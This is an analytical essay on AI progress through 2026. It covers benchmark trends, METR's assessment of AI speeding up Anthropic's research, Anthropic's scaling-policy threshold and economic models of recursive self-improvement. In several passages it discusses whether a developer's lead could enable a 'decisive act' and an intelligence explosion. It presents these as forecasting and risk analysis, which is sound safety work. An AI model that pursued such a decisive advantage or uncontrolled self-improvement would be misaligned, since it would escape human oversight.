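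The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is the clearest jump in the record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on the ECI in June of that year, and o1 scored about 142 in December. At the earlier rate of about eight points a year, that gain would have taken 18 months instead of six, which put o1 about a year ahead of the earlier trend. METR's time horizons show a jump of almost the same size. The horizon rose from five or six minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 40 minutes for o1 seven months later, which is nearly three doublings. At the earlier rate of one doubling every six and a half months, that would also have taken about 18 months.

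However, the horizon exaggerates this jump. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian recalculated METR's results without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian found that tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model that improves slightly can cross most of that range at once. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

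Fithian's result doesn't explain the fast growth since then. He found a nearly straight line above 30 minutes, and the growth was in that range, with the best horizon rising from one hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026. That is 3.6 doublings in just under a year, or about one every three months.

### Whether Claude Mythos Preview broke the trend

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview about two months after Opus 4.6, and its skill at breaking into computers made many people think that progress had suddenly accelerated. METR tested an early version in March 2026, about six weeks after Opus 4.6 came out. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubling every four months, the trend would put task length at about 16 hours by then, which matches METR's lower estimate. The measurement therefore fits the trend, but its range of 8.5 to 55 hours is too wide to rule out a large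 jump. A true value of 55 hours would mean almost nine months of progress in six weeks, while 8.5 would mean that Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6.

Todd also compared Mythos Preview's results on two versions of the ECI. Outside estimates put it at about 161 on Epoch AI's version, close to the trend. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at 14 points a year the best score would have reached about 159 by April 2026, and the extra two points amount to less than two months of progress. On Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, published in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview appeared to represent six months of progress in two. Todd guessed that the AECI contains more programming and more *agentic* tasks, in which a system carries out many steps by itself, while Epoch AI's index depends more on difficult mathematics.

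A commenter under Todd's article pointed out that both readings come from the same data. Naam made the outside estimate by converting Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google. The two readings therefore differ mainly in what they compare the model with. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, as Todd notes, so a large gain over its own earlier models could bring it level with the best of the others without being a jump for the whole field.

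Todd also used the AECI to predict a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, which is too long for METR to measure, and an 80% horizon of about six hours. Naam's version of METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of about four hours, less than Todd predicted but four times the one hour he gave for Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubled every four months, that increase would take eight months, but it took about two. The 80% horizon is better evidence of a jump than the 50% horizon because METR has many more tasks around four hours than above 16. However, the comparison uses only two models, and Todd judged that Opus 4.6 was on the 80% trend or slightly below it, so some of the gain may be recovery from a weak result.

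Todd considered four explanations: chance or catching up, an unusually large training run, general skills that make long tasks no harder than short ones, and AI speeding up Anthropic's own research. He found the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large. A company can't keep making its models five times larger every two months, so a jump like this brings later progress forward, and the trend should then catch up.

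The autumn results are consistent with that. A working week is 40 hours, which is 1.7 doublings more than Opus 4.6's 12 hours. At one doubling every four months, that increase should take about seven months, and GPT-6 Astra appeared seven months after Opus 4.6. But if Mythos Preview had already reached 40 hours in the spring, as Todd expected, the longest task horizon hardly grew over the summer. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

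Anthropic's own series looks less like a temporary jump. According to Naam, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that the AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single step at Mythos Preview with no change in the rate, but argues that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. A forum user who replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) thought that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well. So Anthropic may have had both a jump and a lasting acceleration, even though the best public models from all companies stayed near the trend.

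### When one benchmark leaps

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar puzzle environments in which a system has to work out the rules for itself. People can solve all of them. When the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, calling Astra "a meaningful step change".

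The S-shaped curve explains how the score could leap during these months while the ECI rose at close to its usual rate. While a test is far too hard for every system, large improvements in ability barely change the score. Once ability comes close to the difficulty of the questions, the same improvement raises the score by tens of points. If the scores are treated as simple success rates, the odds of success rose from 1:200 to about 3:7 over the four months to July, tripling each month. Over the next six weeks they rose to 1.7:1, a rate of slightly less than tripling each month. On this scale there is no leap in September, though three scores from two companies are weak evidence of a trend.

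OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on the same test. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the puzzles and manages what it remembers. The 62.7% score comes from a neutral harness that the foundation uses for every developer's models, while the 99.9% score comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed. The gap between the two scores is larger than the gain from July to September, so anyone who compared them would mistake a change of software for a jump in capability.

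The process view relies on people seeing a dangerous ability in a weak form first. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from almost zero to more than 50% in under six months, while general progress stayed fairly steady. If a dangerous skill developed the same way, a test in March could find almost no sign of it, and the next generation of models could have it by September. Testers could reduce this problem by including easier versions of each task, which would show improvement earlier.

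### Real work

Nearly all of these tests use tasks that a computer can mark. Companies can train AI very efficiently on such tasks because they can reward correct answers automatically, and Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. METR's November update included a few tasks that depend on judgement. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research and found none of the designs good enough. The best, by Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which tried six models on work from its own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

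Naam argues that the gap is enormous. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI, he calculates that the 80% horizon on real research work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 33 is about 20 months of progress, so a constant gap of that size would delay the effects of AI without slowing them. But Naam finds the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

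Progress looks better when measured at lower success rates. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, they went from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. Staff may have given the agents different work as the agents improved, which could have raised or lowered these figures. Together with Naam's calculation, the figures suggest that AI is getting better at long tasks faster than it is becoming reliable at short ones. A company planning a decisive act would need reliability most, because it couldn't accept an attempt with a 50% chance of failing.

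Revenue is another check that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd puts the leading companies' combined revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. Some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since its revenue had been growing about ten times a year and OpenAI's three to four times.

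### Continuity and speed

The evidence favours Christiano's view that the technology improves continuously. The largest well-supported jump in general ability since GPT-4 came in 2024 and was worth about a year of progress at the slow rate of the time. Mythos Preview may have added a jump worth several months. Neither resembles the atomic bomb, which had no weaker version that people could study in use. This evidence supports Yudkowsky's opponents only up to the present level of ability, since he predicts that the break will come later and may not show up on benchmarks. Smooth progress in general ability also doesn't guarantee much warning about any particular skill.

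Progress has been very fast, and in 2026 it was faster than forecasters who relied on the older trend expected. In April 2026, Lee assumed that task length would keep doubling every six or seven months and projected that AI would reach week-long tasks in 2027. GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached them in September 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's January update, put growth at about ten times a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, as companies reached the limit of how much they could increase spending on the newer kind of training. In November, METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still growth of ten times a year.

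It is less clear whether the rate itself is rising. Todd reports that many people expect it to, because a system that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to continue for several months. The commenter on his article replied that handling multi-week tasks well does not make a junior programmer ready to lead a project lasting years. Epoch AI found that several kinds of accelerating curve fit the past data about as well as its two straight lines, so the data can't show whether the rate is rising.

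At the measured rate, with task length doubling every four months, a developer three months ahead can complete tasks roughly 1.7 times as long as its rivals can, and one a year ahead can complete tasks roughly eight times as long. A lead of a few months would give a developer the superiority that a decisive act requires only if the lead grew considerably or the rate rose.

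## How much AI already speeds up AI research

A developer's lead could grow if AI made its researchers much faster than everyone else's. *Research uplift* is the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's output, so a researcher with an uplift of 2 does two days' work in one. Uplift is hard to measure, partly because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

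In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to the trial's abstract, which appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

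The programmers therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. METR examined 20 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown, such as the projects' size and code standards. It could not entirely rule out that the trial's design had affected the result, but the slowdown held up across its analyses.

The trial tested tools from the first half of 2025, when the best systems could complete one- to two-hour tasks about half the time. By February 2026, METR had newer data and was writing about how AI speeds up programmers. The finding that participants misjudged their own productivity is probably the more lasting result, because much of the later evidence relies on similar self-estimates.

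In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the measure, and their speed by 3. METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value because, for example, people may use a fast tool for small jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate falls in the months when METR's trial measured a slowdown, although the people and the work were different. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than other respondents, which METR considers a tentative reason to doubt the size of the reported gains.

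Anthropic has made larger claims about its own staff. In April 2026, it suggested that Claude Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic benefits as much from AI as it would from having no AI but a technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls an uplift of that size very unlikely.

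METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

### What the companies count

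Companies also publish measures that don't depend on how productive people feel, the simplest being the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its main code) in May, and in its August risk report it described the share as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This share is weak evidence of speed, since a programmer who has to specify and check every line may save little time.

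The volume of code is more informative. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) argues that this implies a research uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, assuming that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. He presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. He says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

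A simple model shows how eightfold code could mean much less than eightfold research. Suppose research output is proportional to

C^a × R^(1−a)

where C is the amount of code, R is all the other work, such as choosing and interpreting experiments, and a is the weight of code. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. If code rises eightfold, the other work stays the same and a is one third, output doubles. If half of the new code is padding, the useful amount has risen only fourfold and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. Kwa's conclusion therefore depends a great deal on the quality of the code, which the count of lines doesn't measure.

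Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures AI's role in a wider range of tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can take a general instruction and do most of the task from start to finish, with human oversight. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did not have full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

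These percentages don't translate directly into a speedup. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking up any human time and contributed nothing to the rest, researchers would get 1.35 times as much done. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower, because people have to supervise the work it leads. Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

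Anthropic also measured how much of this effort goes into safety, which bears on whether AI will help make systems safe as well as more powerful. In one week of July 2026, safety received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power used for research that AI itself was driving. Anthropic calls both figures conservative, and some safety research needs human expertise more than computing power.

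In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. Since OpenAI's agents still failed most four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, the system presumably fails most tasks that take several days. The company's next goal is an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

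### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

None of these figures shows whether the models are improving faster. The best evidence on that question is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

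METR saw most of the information it asked for. The list Mowshowitz reproduces includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, the volume of code, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, though these excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

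The main measurement is that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The graph that dprkay replotted shows a newer trend of about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of roughly 15.

METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is a judgement about all the evidence, although some accounts present it as a confidence interval. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 applies only to the index. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, says the estimate represents the views of most, but not all, of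 the METR staff on the project. It also says that a large acceleration would be surprising because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on more computing power, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It thinks AI caused most of it, perhaps about 80%, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes that figure as very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and AI's contribution has grown since.

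Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Kinniment and colleagues found that no model could design a good enough evaluation for METR's own research, which also suggests that people are still necessary. As long as they are, a company planning a decisive act would need the cooperation of its researchers, whom Critch expects to talk and change jobs.

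In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their productivity by the same factor as the programmers in METR's trial, the real multiple would be about 8, but nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same.

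METR also looked for *bottlenecks*, shortages that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, data, or the computing power for training and experiments, but its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Whether the speed-up can sustain itself depends on these shortages and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

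### How far the result can be trusted

Most of the evidence is secret. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it did so to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR says much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement more than it considers ideal.

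Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals on the day the report came out. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His argument for secrecy is reasonable if the missing pages describe methods, but without those pages outsiders cannot check the 80% share, on which most of the report's importance depends.

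The index measures tasks with answers that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate improvement in vaguer work, and METR is less sure how the acceleration extends to such work. Naam's figures for real research at OpenAI and Google suggest that the exaggeration can be large, but Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released equally detailed data. METR also says its estimate may be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has at times understated the growth of AI's effects in the world.

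METR's estimate also depends on the method. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The analysis of Anthropic's models alone may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would undermine the claim of a doubling. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case comparing them with other companies' models understates Anthropic's progress.

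Another possibility is that Anthropic really did accelerate, but because it got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. After METR's report came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's doubling of pace in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company has sped up once, so the industry as a whole has not doubled its pace twice to reach four times the old rate.

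OpenAI's record strengthens this objection, because its faster rate continued in a roughly straight line after 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. A lasting doubling can evidently happen without AI doing much of the research. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out this explanation, since a company can get more from the same growth in computing power by using it for a better kind of training. METR accepts that other causes mattered in late 2025 and that Anthropic's earlier rate may have been unusually low. The material Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI now sustains the faster pace.

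The companies' reports of growing use of AI in research fit METR's account and count against the sceptical explanation, since it would be surprising if so much assistance had no effect. METR, which had access to the internal figures, still favoured AI as the main cause. AI has probably sped up Anthropic's progress noticeably, but we can't tell from the public evidence whether it accounts for most of the doubling.

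### Anthropic's own threshold

The size of the speed-up has practical consequences for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation must plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

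Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up rose over the following months but stayed below 2 times. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In September the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae explains.

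Before METR's report appeared, Anthropic had written in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version, thinks the company has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on how fast Anthropic is progressing and where it stands under its policy.

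Some of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. In its August statement, Anthropic compared research with AI to research at the same date without it, while METR compared current progress with progress before October 2025. Suppose progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would then be about 1.18 times the old rate, so AI would be speeding it up by a factor of about 1.6. METR's main figures are therefore compatible with AI not yet having doubled the pace.

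The policy's threshold uses a third comparison, between the present rate and the *fastest* rate that Anthropic sustained before AI mattered. If some part of the period before October 2025 was faster than its average, the present rate is less than 1.9 times that peak. The index's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, so whether Anthropic has crossed it is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic, which is about to sell its shares, makes that judgement itself.

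### From twofold progress to tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates the speedup for researchers at about tenfold.

First, researchers supply only part of the progress, by finding *compute multipliers*, software improvements that get more out of the same chips. The rest comes from training models with more computing power. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If software supplied two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. These figures match Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

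Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra again uses a Cobb–Douglas function, this time with two equally weighted inputs: researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Software progress then grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour.

Third, ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about the old rate. AI therefore has to provide a growing uplift just to maintain the new pace. If the effort needed doubled with each year's worth of progress at the old rate, a company that made two years' progress in one would need an extra doubling of labour by the end of that year. Cotra guesses that the uplift needed after several months of faster progress is about 10, but says substantially more or less is plausible.

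Cotra means that researchers would do everything ten times faster, including thinking, reading and talking. This would be worth far more than having ten times as many staff, because so many people would get in one another's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up however many people it hired.

Her estimate is very sensitive to the first number. The table applies her first two steps to several values from METR's assessment. It assumes that software produced half of the earlier progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

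| Overall progress, relative to the old rate | Software progress needed | Research uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 |

METR's figure of 1.4, from the analysis that includes all developers' models, implies an uplift of about 3. The implied uplift is also lower if some of the acceleration would have happened without AI. If that share is a fifth, the uplift implied by a figure of 1.9 falls from 7.8 to about 4.

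The equal weights in the second step matter just as much. Tripling software progress would take an uplift of about 5 if labour had a weight of two thirds, but 27 if it had a weight of one third. A Cobb–Douglas function also assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If every idea needed a fixed amount of computing power to test, the supply of computing power would soon limit even infinitely fast researchers.

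Cotra's calculation also assumes that computing power for experiments kept growing at its old rate. METR's confident statement is about training compute, which can grow at a different rate. If Anthropic had four times as much computing power for experiments as the old trend predicts, an uplift of only about 2.25 would be enough to triple software progress. The figures that could settle this are not public.

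Index points also may not measure the kind of progress Cotra describes. She first assumes that if the AECI grows twice as fast, so does *effective compute*, which is training compute times the compute multipliers. But if the recent software improvements helped most with the easily checked tasks in the index, researchers could have doubled its growth with a smaller general improvement, and therefore a smaller uplift.

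Cotra notes that her result is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The match adds little support for her estimate, which covers all of a researcher's work, because the staff may have been thinking only of the tasks they do with AI. Several forecasters had expected much less from AI this year. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with the modelling, had predicted that progress would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast, according to Mowshowitz. The first two steps give an uplift of 2.6 if progress is 1.3 times as fast, and 25 if it is 3 times as fast, which is METR's upper figure, so almost any answer from the staff would have matched some reading of the assessment.

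## Whether the speed-up can feed on itself

If AI makes a company's researchers ten times as productive, the company's pace rises once and stays there unless something raises it again. Many people expect AI to keep raising it, because better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Two of the obstacles in Cotra's calculation work against this loop: ideas get harder to find, and experiments need computing power.

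*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, focuses on the software part of the loop. A company can use a better AI model in its own research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an *intelligence explosion* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

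### A simple model of the loop

Let A be software capability, meaning how much a fixed set of chips can do. If AI does the research, doubling A doubles the company's research labour. Let a be the return to that labour, so that doubling it multiplies research output by 2^a. Let b be how fast ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling of A makes the next doubling 2^b times as hard. Then

growth rate of A = k × A^(a − b)

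where k depends on the computing power available. With no extra computing power, progress accelerates only if a exceeds b.

Suppose b is 1 and a is 1.2. Doubling A multiplies research output by 2.3 and makes the next doubling twice as hard, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, five doublings take just under four years and the sixth takes six months. If a is 0.8 instead, doubling A multiplies research output by only 1.74 and still makes the next doubling twice as hard, so each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. Five doublings then take almost seven years, and the sixth takes two.

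Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same equation from the economist Charles Jones's model of economic growth. In that model, new ideas arrive at a rate proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is research labour. Replacing L with computing power times A gives a growth rate that is proportional to A^(λ−β), so a is λ and b is β.

Several papers on this subject use a number called r, but not all define it the same way. Ord's r is 1 + a − b, while Chan and colleagues use r for the ratio a/b. Both pass 1 exactly when a passes b, and both equal a when b is 1. Setting b to 1 is harmless because software capability has no natural units, so only the ratio of a to b can be measured.

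### Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why this doesn't follow. It distinguishes *R&D automatability*, where AI can make technical improvements as well as human researchers at the same cost, from *self-sustaining acceleration*, where progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no more people or computing power. A company could automate all its research and still not reach self-sustaining acceleration, for example if a is only 0.8.

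Such a company could still pull far ahead for several years. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies now employ. If automation raised the pace tenfold at a company whose software capability had been doubling once a year, that capability would double between six and seven times in the first year even at a = 0.8, a roughly hundredfold gain. The pace would take about six years to fall back to its old level. The lead premise therefore doesn't depend on self-sustaining acceleration, although it would make a large lead more likely.

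METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic was also adding staff and chips, so the finding doesn't establish whether the speed-up can sustain itself.

### Estimates of the return to research

Chan and colleagues rely mainly on an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used the history of AI progress to estimate the ratio a/b in three areas of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months, so a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

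That timing depends heavily on where a falls in its range. In the simple model with b = 1, for the pace to reach tenfold within 18 months, the first doubling must take about nine months if a is 1.9, but less than three months if a is 1.2. At the low end, then, automation would need to have sped things up a great deal before the feedback loop took over.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the published estimates with Tadepalli's own. The last column gives the simple model's result for each estimate.

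| Area of research | Central estimate of a/b | Range | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Efficiency of AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.95 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.87 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.84 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.54 |

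Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1. All these figures come from periods when people did nearly all the research and computing power was growing, so they may not hold for AI researchers working with a fixed set of chips.

### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli, an economist at the research group GovAI, objects to treating AI labour as a single quantity. That would imply that enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

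The speed-up needs gains in both efficiency and capability to feed on itself. If only efficiency improved, people would become the limit on the tasks that AI can't do. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far progress on one task can make up for lack of progress on another, unlimited computing power would raise research output at most sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%. If no task could make up for another, the limits would be twofold and tenfold. If only capability improved, the company would spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

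To measure capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's test. By his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The return on capability is then 3.45, well above the required 1. METR's test may not resemble real research, and Naam found much slower progress on actual work at OpenAI. But with Tadepalli's other figures unchanged, the return would fall below 1 only if the horizon on real research grew less than a third as fast as he assumes.

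The return on efficiency is only 1.07. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the number of researchers about 2.4-fold, so a small error in either could reverse the result. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate one. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

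His model shows that an explosion doesn't require full automation, since some tasks in the model always remain for people. It can't be used to predict what would happen if none remained. It also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which may be the most serious obstacle.

### Whether today's loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI now adds to research. By their condition, the speed-up sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: how much software improves when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI improves, and how much AI improves when software does.

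They set the first part to 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they find that multiplying efficiency by *e* (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the speed-up to feed on itself, the second part then has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each additional point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have needed to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

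The actual return seems lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% a point. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

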